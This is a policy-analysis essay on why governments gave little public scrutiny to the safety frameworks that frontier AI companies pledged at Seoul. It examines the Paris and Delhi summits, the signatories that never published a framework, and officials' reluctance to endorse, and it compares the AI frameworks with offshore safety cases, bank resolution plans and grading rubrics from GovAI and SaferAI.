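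A voluntary pledge applies only to the companies that choose to make it. A leading developer that stays out can ignore the pledge and perhaps win customers from more careful rivals. The host therefore has reason to want each extra signature, for safety as well as prestige. Official grades would make signing riskier for companies. In 2023 the reviewers who scored six companies' policies gave Meta an F, while companies that Britain had not asked for a policy got no grade. If a government gave such grades, a company with a mediocre framework would look worse than one that had never signed, and its lawyers might advise it not to sign.

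The same episode gives a reason to doubt that bad public grades would keep companies away. All six companies signed the Seoul commitments seven months later, including Meta and Amazon, which had each received an E. However, the grades came from academics, and a government's would probably hurt more.

### Sixteen signatures in Seoul

The hosts were proud of the signatories' geographic range, and the UK government titled its press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Nine of the sixteen companies were American, two each came from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one each came from Canada, France and China. The release named China's Zhipu and the Emirati Technology Innovation Institute before any other signatory. Rishi Sunak said that leading companies from such different regions had never before made the same safety promises,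 and Michelle Donelan welcomed "better representation across the globe".

Zhipu's signature was especially valuable because the Chinese government did not sign the declaration that other governments signed in Seoul. Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), point out that China had signed the previous declaration at Bletchley and that Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. A host that wanted broad participation therefore had little reason to ask first whether Zhipu could write a decent framework.

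Hosts might also have loosened the wording to keep companies willing to sign. Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "if at all" made the pledge easier to accept. In the press release, OpenAI's Anna Makanju said the company was particularly glad that the commitments emphasised refining approaches as the science advanced, and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto praised their flexibility. Those remarks are consistent with bargaining over the wording, but also with drafters thinking that fixed rules would soon be out of date. An earlier, stricter draft or an account from someone in the negotiations would be better evidence of bargaining.

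A quote in the release shows more clearly that the hosts accepted some disagreement about what the pledge was for. The pledge was about severe risks, but Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, who had just signed it, said he was encouraged by the growing focus on "the most pressing concerns", among which he listed misinformation, data security and bias. Cohere's framework later covered mostly the kind of harm he had listed, which a simple coverage check would have found.

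Others quoted in the release expected people to use the frameworks to judge companies. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, thought the commitments would help the public decide whether individual companies were doing enough. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of Inflection AI, looked forward to discussing his company's framework alongside the others in France.

The Seoul summit, however, is a weak test of the diplomatic explanation. In May 2024, few of the companies had a framework that anyone could grade, and they had until February 2025 to publish one. Even a host determined to grade harshly would have had little to announce except the signatures.

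### Paris, where the frameworks fell due

Dennis and colleagues published their advice to the Paris summit a few weeks before it opened. They wanted the summits to become "the definitive global forum for tracking progress" on the companies' commitments. At each meeting, companies would update the other participants on their frameworks and so face regular public scrutiny. Dennis and colleagues also wanted the summit to seek more signatories, particularly from China, and hoped that Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance would join.

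They warned that "demanding too much too quickly" could undermine participation, especially with a new administration arriving in Washington. They thought that securing the existing commitments might matter more than strengthening them. But they still recommended progress reports, so they thought it was safe to ask companies about progress on their frameworks.

France gave the AI Action Summit five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* lists a scientific conference, a weekend of cultural events for the public, and then a forum at the Grand Palais. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organisers promised to showcase 50 projects in the public interest and to move AI "from science fiction to reality".

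None of the companies presented its framework at the summit, according to Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. She writes in *France's AI Action Summit* that many signatories had published their frameworks as promised, but used the summit to talk about innovation and show new products.

The presentations took place outside the main summit venue. Participating organisations hastily arranged sessions in hotels around the city on the frameworks and on new security threats, according to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped to score the companies' policies in 2023. His account appears in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review that governments had launched at Bletchley, was at the main venue but in a back room. An OECD calendar also lists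 a panel on safety at frontier labs, at an event separate from the one in the Grand Palais.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, a disappointed participant, writes that the organisers "excised" discussion of risk, while Caroli says only that leaders played it down. But both report that the companies did not present their frameworks from the main stage.

Fear of grading companies does not easily explain why France didn't invite the eleven companies with frameworks onto the stage and thank them. Doing so would have given them some credit for their work without giving any company a poor rating, so it should have appealed to a host that wanted to keep signatories happy.

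One possible answer is that praising eleven companies would have drawn attention to the ones that were missing. Mistral, France's best-known AI developer, had signed the Seoul commitments but had no public framework. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* complains of "endless promotions" of Mistral and other French start-ups, and says that a former French digital minister co-founded Mistral. The organisers had a motive to avoid the subject, but that doesn't show they acted on it.

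France may also have worried more about losing governments than companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a Times report that the United States insisted that the summit's statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental effects or the United Nations. Vice President JD Vance told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety." A session on how American companies might prevent catastrophes could have annoyed his delegation, even if the companies had been happy to take part.

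If the hosts wanted everyone to sign the final statement, they failed. CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs as signatories, while HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64. China signed, but the United States and Britain refused. The Americans reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation, inclusion and the environment. A British spokesperson said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little to address the harder questions of national security.

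Britain's refusal weakens the diplomatic explanation a little further. Britain had done more than any other government to collect the companies' pledges, and it was willing to break a consensus of some sixty governments over a text it considered too weak. It could presumably have tolerated the awkwardness of naming the companies that had missed their deadline.

### A new set of promises in Delhi

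India held the next summit in February 2026, two summits after the Seoul pledge. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie India collection, Singh et al. describe how the summits' focus moved from existential risks at Bletchley to the "real-world impact" of AI in Delhi.

India had its own pledge for companies, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), Indian firms signed alongside leading frontier developers. The companies promised to publish anonymous, aggregated findings about how people use their systems. They also made a commitment on multilingual evaluations, which test how well a system works in different languages. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* explains that the usage data should help governments make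 policy on jobs, skills and productivity.

This information is useful, but it has little to do with when a company should withhold a dangerous model. Promises to share it are also easier to keep, because a company can publish statistics about its users without committing to stop anything.

Frontier safety was again discussed at a hotel. Hours after the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced the commitments, AI Safety Connect, a group that had organised three events around the summit, held an evening on the subject at the Imperial. The group's co-founder Cyrus Hodes welcomed the commitments but "pressed for more", according to *AISC, DGA Group convene industry leaders to address frontier AI safety*, a press release published by LatestLY.

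It is not clear that any official reported in Delhi on what had happened to the Seoul frameworks, and the summit had no obvious process for such reporting. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) criticises the governments' declaration for setting out principles without a way to hold anyone to them, and expresses hope that a United Nations forum will supply measurable indicators.

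The November 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report provided the closest thing to an official count. It found that at least twelve companies had a framework, more than double the number at the start of the year, according to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025). This was good news about the industry as a whole. Governments could find the names of the signatories that had not published a framework on METR's website.

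### The companies that published nothing

When the twenty signatories are sorted by the country of their headquarters, METR's December 2025 count is uncomfortable for hosts who had celebrated the range of countries represented.

| Home country | Signatories | With a framework | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | 3 | 0 | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |
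| South Korea | 2 | 1 | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | 1 | 1 | None |
| France | 1 | 0 | Mistral |

Nine of the eleven American companies had published a framework, but only three of the nine from elsewhere had, so most of the geographical breadth that Sunak praised consisted of signatures alone. The two companies that the press release mentioned first had not published one, and neither had Inflection, whose co-founder had looked forward to discussing its framework in France.

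None of the eight is known to have received an official penalty or public rebuke. The UK government was still adding names to the list of signatories days before the Paris deadline.

Ministers had a good opportunity to mention the missing frameworks that July, when Clark answered the question about all the signatories. At least eight had no framework that METR could count, and she could have named them without giving an opinion on any threshold or safeguard.

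The Chinese companies were a harder case because British officials had few ways to put pressure on them, and China's government had not signed the Seoul declaration. Zhang and colleagues report that seventeen Chinese companies, including the three that GovAI's researchers had hoped would join the Seoul pledge, signed separate safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance in December 2024. The signatories promised to assess their models before release and test them throughout their use. Publication was patchy in China too. A survey by the Beijing group Concordia AI found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations.

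But Mistral is in France and IBM is in the United States, so distance from Beijing cannot explain all the silence. The Midas Project argued in February 2025 that governments had a duty to stop companies from getting good publicity from safety promises they did not keep.

Public reminders may have some effect. An early version of METR's list named NVIDIA among the companies without a framework, and NVIDIA had published one by December 2025. It might have done so anyway, but being named evidently didn't deter it from taking part.

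This limits how much a fear of harsh grades can explain. Checking whether a company has published a framework involves no grade, and the companies had set the deadline themselves. Diplomacy might still explain the lack of checks, since a company would also be embarrassed to appear on a government's list of those that missed the deadline. But it would remain unclear why officials would rather protect companies that had broken the promise than reward those that had kept it.

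### Whether governments still cared

Perhaps officials had become more interested in investment, and France left the frameworks off the main programme because it wanted to talk about money and jobs. In that case, it would have left them off even if every document had been excellent.

President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a European programme of €200 billion. Britain had capped its summit at 100 people, while France invited more than 1,000. Caroli writes that the large number of guests made agreement much harder but helped France attract interest and investment. Broad participation had mattered in Seoul because it put more companies under the same promise, whereas in Paris it mattered at least partly because it brought in investors and customers.

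Ó hÉigeartaigh believes the organisers were also adapting to the American election. He admits he underestimated how quickly political priorities were changing, and thought the appetite for significant regulation had waned. CSIS notes that Britain removed "safety" from its institute's name days after the summit.

This reading fits France better than Britain. On 15 January 2025, less than four weeks before the Paris summit, the British government told Parliament that it still intended to place binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, building on the commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul (UK Parliament, 2025). Two months earlier, it had held the San Francisco conference on frameworks, which it probably would not have done if it had lost interest. Its interest may have faded later, as the promised law did not appear, but the change was slower than the speeches in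 Paris suggest.

The way the summits were organized may have discouraged evaluation, even if no one feared offending the companies or had decided that safety no longer mattered. Britain and South Korea had collected the pledges, but France inherited the deadline, and no permanent staff carried the work from one host to the next. Dennis and colleagues wanted a regular timetable, a narrower agenda and a clearer way of choosing hosts, partly to keep the series from losing direction. A new host also gets more attention for a promise of its own than for checking on its predecessor's. India could announce two new commitments in Delhi, whereas a report on the Seoul frameworks would have shown that Mistral and Zhipu still hadn't published one.

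Tact and indifference both lead to public silence, so they are hard to tell apart without private records. If officials cared about the frameworks but didn't want to embarrass anyone, then after February 2025 they probably wrote to the companies that hadn't published one to ask when to expect it. If they had lost interest, they probably wrote nothing. The diplomatic explanation would also gain support if early drafts of the Paris programme included a session on frameworks that was dropped after a complaint from a company or from Washington. If no draft included such a session, France probably had other priorities from the start.

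The events of 2026 offer another way to compare indifference and tact as explanations. Since the attack on Hugging Face, ministers in several countries have become interested in AI safety again. If indifference was the main obstacle, they should now be publicly asking the remaining signatories for their frameworks. If they still say nothing about Mistral or IBM, tact becomes more plausible, although the pledge may be so old that nobody in office feels responsible for it.

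Britain is the easiest place to look for the private evidence, because its technology department has already released some of its plans for the San Francisco conference in response to freedom of information requests. Somebody could next request any letters the department sent to the eight companies after the Paris deadline.

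## Reluctance to appear to endorse company documents

An official who has formed an opinion of a safety framework may still prefer not to share it. If the opinion is favourable, the company can quote it as government approval, and the official shares the blame if a model later causes a disaster. If it is unfavourable, the company may dispute it. British and American officials have been careful not to approve AI models, but they mostly said this was because the science was immature, and they were much less careful about praising frameworks. Other regulators judge safety documents written by companies and still leave the companies responsible for safety.

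### Why silence can look safest

If AISI had announced that the hypothetical rule about biological weapons was adequate, the company could have put the verdict in its sales material, shown it to legislators considering a stricter law, and cited it in court. If somebody had then used the model to make a weapon, MPs would have asked why the government had approved the rule. AISI might have meant only that the rule was good enough for that year's models, provided the company followed it, but few headlines would have included those conditions.

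If AISI had called the rule inadequate, the company would have asked what standard it had used, and competitors with weaker rules might have escaped criticism only because AISI hadn't assessed them yet. Officials can avoid these arguments by not commenting.

Companies mention government scrutiny when they launch models. When Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it said in its announcement that the American and British safety institutes had tested the model. The institutes published their report four weeks later, with a warning against reading the results as a sign of safety.

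An official who is afraid of endorsing companies' frameworks should be more nervous about praising them than about criticizing them. Under the diplomatic explanation, by contrast, a summit host who doesn't want to offend companies should be happy to praise their frameworks.

### What the official disclaimers cover

The UK Government was cautious from the start. When it published a list of practices in October 2023, it said that companies did not have to enact them and that it was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies". It thought companies were best placed to decide which practices applied to them. It also offered the list as a guide to "what good policy might look like" and wanted readers to use it to compare the companies, but it did not say which companies had good policies.

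The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) was similarly careful about models. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) repeats that AISI would not designate any system as "safe". It also warns that companies receive AISI's feedback "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy", giving as its reason that safety testing is a young science with almost no established standards. The industry seems to have understood AISI's position, since Buckley (2024), in *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations*, told members of the trade body techUK that AISI did not intend its evaluations to label models "safe" or "unsafe".

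When AISI published test results in May 2024, it declined to say which companies' models it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, so no company could advertise a good result or dispute a bad one. AISI may have withheld the names to avoid appearing to endorse a company, but it could also have promised the companies confidentiality.

In November, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) said in their joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that nobody should take the results as an indication that the model was safe or fit for release. They added that comparisons with other models were not endorsements. They had tested only a few kinds of ability, for a limited time, with methods that were still changing.

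With those warnings in place, the institutes published quite specific findings. The American team reported that the model, with access to software tools, did better than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British team withheld its biology results but published its work on hacking and on the model's safeguards. Disclaimers therefore allowed the institutes to publish a partial judgement about a named company's product, and AISI could have put a similar disclaimer on a review of a framework.

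American officials also have a general rule against endorsement. NIST, which houses CAISI, tests and calibrates instruments for manufacturers. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Use of results or reports* bars customers from using NIST's results to suggest that NIST "approves, recommends, or endorses" the manufacturer or guarantees how an item will perform later. NIST says that remaining impartial about commercial products is in the national interest.

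NIST's rule, unlike AISI's warnings about immature science, is about endorsement. But it presupposes that NIST will produce findings, since it limits what customers may do with them. A manufacturer whose main standards NIST has periodically calibrated may still say so. Similarly, a company could say that CAISI had read its framework as long as it didn't imply that CAISI approved of it. However, the rule is an agreement with NIST's customers, so it might not bind a company whose framework CAISI had reviewed without being asked.

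None of these documents gives fear of endorsement as a reason for not reviewing frameworks. They show that officials were cautious about approval, but it is only an inference that the same caution kept them from judging the frameworks. Much stronger evidence would be the testimony of a current or former official who remembered withholding a review for this reason, or a draft of a minister's answer about Google from which a lawyer had deleted a verdict.

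### Praise without review

Ministers' public statements don't fit well with a reluctance to appear to endorse company documents. Michelle Donelan welcomed six companies' policies on the day they came out, and in 2025 Feryal Clark welcomed Google's framework. A company can quote a minister's welcome more easily than a technical review, because the welcome is short and friendly and lists no gaps. In its 2023 press release, the UK Government included a disclaimer about its own list of practices, but did not warn readers that officials had not assessed the companies' policies.

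Officials might answer that Donelan had praised the act of publishing, not the policies themselves. Her words support this, since she welcomed "AI developers publishing their safety policies". Clark's statement is harder to defend this way because she praised a specific part of the framework's content.

So officials praised frameworks in public and did not criticise them, although people who feared appearing to endorse companies should have avoided praise more than criticism. This pattern fits the diplomatic explanation better. Only AISI's scientists may have feared endorsing companies, since they wrote the disclaimers while ministers welcomed the frameworks. In that case, the fear might explain why AISI published no reviews, but not why ministers never asked for one.

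Staying silent about company frameworks has also drawn criticism. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that AISI's approach did not provide appropriate assurance that AI systems were safe, and called for new legal powers. After the attack on Hugging Face, Dame Chi Onwurah asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient, although it had not approved OpenAI's framework.

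Banking offers a clearer example. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review that blamed both the bank's managers and the Fed's own supervisors, who had found problems but not done enough about them. The supervisors shared the blame even though they had kept their criticisms confidential, as American bank supervisors normally do.

### How Britain accepts offshore safety cases

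Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, has to take a position on oil and gas companies' safety documents. The operator of each installation writes a safety case, and the installation cannot operate until HSE accepts the case. Britain set up this system after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people.

HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)* (2006) sets out the 36 principles by which inspectors judge whether a safety case is adequate. Operators must identify every reasonably foreseeable hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluate the risks, and say which further safety measures they considered and whether those were reasonably practicable. Inspectors also look at the company's management, including how it selects contractors and learns from incidents. HSE no longer specifically requires a numerical estimate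 of risk, so inspectors can reach a decision without knowing the exact probability of an explosion. Reviewers of AI frameworks would often have to decide without exact probabilities too.

Operators can respond before HSE decides on a safety case. Oil & Gas Journal's *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators* described the process in the 1990s. Officials first checked that a case contained enough information, then gave it to specialists for detailed assessment. If the specialists found a problem that might prevent acceptance, they sent the operator an "issue note", and HSE would not reject the case until the operator had had a chance to resolve the problem. HSE then sent its decision in writing to the operator and the workforce. Under HSE's *Framework Diagram*, revised in August 2022, officials return a case that has little prospect of acceptance. Much of the dispute that officials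 might fear from a rejection therefore takes place before the decision.

HSE says it decides "if a case for safety has been made". The company has to make the case, and HSE calls the company the "duty holder" because the law places the duties on it. Operators must arrange for independent people to verify important safety equipment, but HSE's guidance for inspectors, *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, says these people have no duties under the regulations. The operator remains responsible for making sure the verification works.

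Acceptance is nevertheless a strong form of approval, since the installation can't operate without it. Under the UK Government's *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), HSE and the secretary of state, "acting jointly", are the authority that accepts safety cases for offshore oil and gas. HSE's *Safety Cases* says that this authority, now called the Offshore Major Accident Regulator, assesses cases against published principles. British ministers have therefore accepted a formal share in decisions about platforms that can explode, which carry hardly less risk of blame than an opinion on an AI company's thresholds.

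HSE also has a lighter procedure, in which a company planning a new installation notifies HSE of the design early. HSE comments on anything that might later make the safety case unacceptable, but does not formally assess or accept the design. AISI could have commented on companies' draft frameworks in this way, and perhaps did so in San Francisco.

### How American regulators fault bank plans

American bank regulators avoid some of the difficulty by looking for faults. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which made the largest banks write resolution plans, often called living wills, for going through bankruptcy quickly and in an orderly way. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) review the plans.

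Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC can jointly find that a bank's plan for its own bankruptcy is "not credible" or would not facilitate an orderly bankruptcy, but the act doesn't require them to certify adequate plans. In April 2016 they rejected the plans of five banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, and published letters explaining what each bank had to fix by October. Wells Fargo did not fix everything, so in December the agencies barred it from setting up international banking entities or buying non-bank companies until it did.

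The FDIC and the Federal Reserve also disagreed publicly about two banks. Only the FDIC found Goldman Sachs's plan not credible, and only the Federal Reserve found Morgan Stanley's not credible. Because the act requires a joint finding, neither bank faced the same formal demand as the other five. The disagreements were embarrassing, but the review system survived them.

The agencies have since distinguished two levels of weakness in a plan. A "deficiency" could undermine the plan's feasibility, and the bank must correct it or face penalties. A "shortcoming" raises questions about feasibility but is less serious. A plan with neither passes, but the agencies have not promised that the bank's failure would be orderly. Each bank's board must approve the plan before the bank submits it, and under the agencies' rules the plan does not bind a bankruptcy court.

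### Wording for an AI framework

AISI could borrow from both systems. A review of the hypothetical rule might read: "We read the version published in March. It does not say what counts as serious help, or which attacks the safeguards must withstand. We have not checked whether the company follows it. The company is responsible for the safety of its models." The company would find little here to advertise, and it would have trouble disputing the two gaps because anyone who reads the rule can see them.

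A favourable review would need more care. A company could still use "we found no deficiencies in the parts we reviewed" in its marketing, although "adequate" would be more useful to it. AISI could copy NIST and let companies say that AISI had reviewed their frameworks, but not that it had approved them. It could make this a condition of any review that relied on confidential information, but it would find it harder to control how a company quoted a published review.

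HSE and the bank regulators have more than careful wording, however.

| | Offshore safety case | Bank resolution plan | AI framework in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must write one | Every operator or owner of an installation | The largest banks | Nobody by law |
| What officials decide | Whether to accept it | Whether it is "not credible" | Nothing in public |
| What happens if it is too weak | The installation cannot operate | The bank must fix it or face restrictions | The company decides |
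| Who is responsible | The duty holder, by law | The bank, whose board approves the plan | The company, by its own promise |

AISI could write its own criteria, but it could not give itself the legal backing that HSE has. HSE is describing the law when it says that an operator is responsible for safety, whereas AISI would be relying mostly on a voluntary pledge if it wrote the same about an AI company's framework.

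HSE and the bank regulators also have to review the documents they receive, so they cannot safely stay silent. If HSE refused to decide on a safety case, a company would have an expensive platform standing idle and would certainly complain. No British AI company needs AISI's opinion before it releases a model, so AISI, unlike HSE, can stay silent for fear of appearing to endorse a company's documents. A law requiring a decision would probably overcome this reluctance.

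The power to refuse also lets HSE act on a bad verdict, because it can keep a platform closed if it finds the safety case inadequate. If AISI publicly found a framework inadequate, the company could still release its next model the following day, and ministers would have to explain why they had let it. Officials might fear that question, which careful wording would not prevent, more than an accusation of having endorsed a company. There is no direct evidence that they thought this way, but it would explain why they were willing to praise frameworks in public but not to criticise them.

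## Vagueness of the documents themselves

Officials can judge only the measures that a company has written down, and many safety frameworks leave the important decisions for later. This vagueness makes it hard to check whether a company has followed its framework, and nearly impossible to declare the framework adequate. Officials may have kept quiet for this reason. But a reader can still list what is missing, as researchers have repeatedly done with the same documents.

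The hypothetical rule about biological weapons commits a company to "adequate" safeguards, so one company could install a strong filter and another a weak one, and both would be following the rule. A reviewer who approved the rule would in effect be approving the judgement of whoever decides what "adequate" means.

### Two clauses from one policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.0, has a clause that outsiders can check and one that leaves the decision to the company, only a few lines apart. Both concern Risk Reports, in which Anthropic describes the dangers of its models and explains why it is going ahead with them. (Anthropic has since adjusted some of the rules for these reports.)

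The first clause, "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months," is about timing, and a reviewer needs only the dates to check it. The first report came out with the policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August seems to be the next one, since it lists a change made in early April as new. If Anthropic published it by 24 August, the company kept its promise. The reviewer could also question whether six months is too long, because a company can release several models in that time.

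The second clause determines which models the reports cover. Anthropic includes all its publicly deployed models, but it includes internal ones "when we determine that these models could pose significant risks" beyond those of the public models. At a minimum, this covers any internal model deployed for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If a report left out such a model, a reviewer could say that Anthropic had broken its rule. But if staff used an unreleased model every day to write code and checked the results themselves, Anthropic could decide that the model posed no significant extra risk and leave it out. The reviewer would then have no grounds to say that Anthropic had broken the rule, but could still conclude that the clause doesn't guarantee that the public will hear about a dangerous internal model.

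Precise promises are also easier to break. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval between tests to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing. It also concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

### What the wording obliges a company to do

At the Paris summit in February 2025, when most of the frameworks were new, Lisa Soder, a researcher at the policy organisation Interface, complained that companies used a lot of language like "we may decide" when they wrote about sharing information with governments (Hersey, 2025, *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*). She thought this was not enough for citizens or governments, and wanted officials to build up their own capacity and consider putting the commitments into law.

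At the same event, Sara Hooker, Cohere's vice president of research, said that her company had written about privacy, security and the effects of its models in different languages, while others had concentrated on "more sci fi, long-term risks". She wished policymakers luck in reconciling the documents. Even clear frameworks would be hard to compare if each company wrote about different dangers, although checking what each one covered would at least show which dangers it had left out.

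*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examined what version 2 of the framework obliges the company to do. The researchers used a method from the study of designed objects, which classifies objects by whether they request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or merely allow an action. A road sign, for example, requests that drivers slow down, while a locked gate refuses to let them through. The researchers applied these categories to the framework clause by clause, for the company's leaders, its Safety Advisory Group and its board.

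The researchers concluded that the framework requests tests in three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI improving itself) but requires none. It allows the chief executive to proceed without the advisory group, which does not "have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board may reverse a decision, but the researchers also classed this as a request.

One clause in OpenAI's framework mixes conditions that outsiders can check with conditions that depend on the company's own judgment. If another developer releases a system with dangerous abilities, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself. It must announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and conclude that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. An outsider could easily check the announcement, but would have to take OpenAI's word for much of the risk assessment.

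The main finding, that the framework demands nothing, is less damning than it sounds. Coggins and colleagues argue this partly on the grounds that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, no voluntary document could demand anything, however precise its wording. They also count 21 of 24 categories of AI risk as low priorities for OpenAI's tests, but these include unfair discrimination and environmental harm, which a framework for severe risks was never meant to cover. The study is most useful to officials as a method for finding out who makes each decision.

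### A rubric that grades vagueness

In September 2024, when only four companies had a safety framework, Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the research organisation GovAI proposed a way for governments and others to grade the frameworks. They argued that regulators might one day have to judge frameworks and should start practising, since the skills would take time to develop. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* has seven criteria and 21 narrower indicators to help graders apply them.

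| Question | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility, robustness |
| Will the company follow it? | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment of the staff responsible |
| Can outsiders confirm both? | Transparency, external scrutiny |

A reviewer judging adequacy asks the first question. To grade credibility, for example, the reviewer looks for a plausible argument that the company's tests and safeguards lower the risk of catastrophe.

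Each criterion gets a grade from A to F. An A means any further improvement would be marginal and the effort clearly matches the stakes. A D means the framework only partly meets the criterion and needs major improvement. For the transparency criterion, graders ask whether outsiders can understand what the commitments entail and the reasons for them. A grader who can't tell what a company means by "adequate" therefore has a reason to mark the framework down.

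The rubric's designers suggest three ways to use it. Outside researchers could fill in a survey, which would keep the grading independent. In a Delphi study, experts would grade the frameworks, discuss their reasons at a workshop and then revise their grades. Third, an auditor could examine confidential documents and interview key staff. Only the auditor could easily find out what a company meant by an unclear clause, and the company would have to agree to the audit.

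The rubric has weaknesses as a tool for officials. Its designers acknowledge that many criteria are hard to measure objectively, that graders may struggle to distinguish six grades, and that all criteria count equally although some probably matter more. They also give no sample commitments, so a company with a D might not know how to earn a B. They published the rubric with made-up grades for five imaginary frameworks and didn't grade any real ones.

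### The SaferAI scores

Stelling and colleagues, in the SaferAI study, graded all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which they took from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four groups:

- risk identification: how the company finds dangers, including ones nobody has thought of yet
- risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it accepts, and which signs of danger call for which standard of protection
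- risk treatment: what safeguards it uses, and how it checks that they still work
- risk governance: who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the company

Each framework is scored against a checklist for each criterion and can get 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A commitment worded as "we will" scores higher than one worded as "we may consider". One criterion is whether the company describes the most risk it will accept. Meta got 75% for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. xAI got 50% because it gave figures for misuse (more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind got 10% for referring to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

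One researcher made the first assessment for three of the groups, and another made it for governance. Two others then reviewed all 780 scores. The team weighted the criteria by importance and gave the four groups equal weight in the overall score.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
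| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
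| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best practice from every company | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

The last row combines the best score that any company earned on each criterion. A company that adopted every leading practice would therefore score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could have written a much more specific framework by copying from the others. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta), perhaps because a company with weaker models can make ambitious promises without having to act on them soon.

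The scores also suggest that the frameworks are vague for two reasons. In governance, the companies' best practices combined would score 75%, but the median score is 20%. Banks have appointed risk officers and auditors for decades, so AI companies know how to do it, but most haven't promised to. In risk analysis, even the combined best practices would score only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods may not exist yet. No company scored above 10% on setting measurable standards for safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on the share of attacks that succeed. An official could reasonably criticise a company for not naming an auditor, but might not know what limit to ask for on successful attacks.

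Anthropic's score of 34% measures how fully and firmly the company has written down the practices on SaferAI's list, not how much risk its framework removes. The researchers gave credit for having a commitment, whether or not it was a good one, so a company could do well with a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model. The study is therefore closer to a detailed coverage check than to an adequacy review. It also doesn't show what companies do in practice. xAI promised in its framework to share test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers normally report them.

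The researchers chose the weights, and their choice affects the ranking. If governance didn't count and the other three groups counted equally, OpenAI would lead with about 33% to Anthropic's 29%, and G42 would drop from third place to fifth. The list of good practices comes from an earlier paper that three of the study's six authors helped write. The study discloses that SaferAI contributed to G42's framework. The team published its reasoning for every score.

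### Frameworks that keep changing

A reviewer also needs the text to stay the same long enough to judge it. Anthropic put four versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026. If a reviewer had started on the first version when it took effect and taken a hundred days, Anthropic would have replaced that version three times before the review was published.

The largest change came in the February rewrite, version 3.0, which dropped the pledge to pause training. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote in the original policy that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind.

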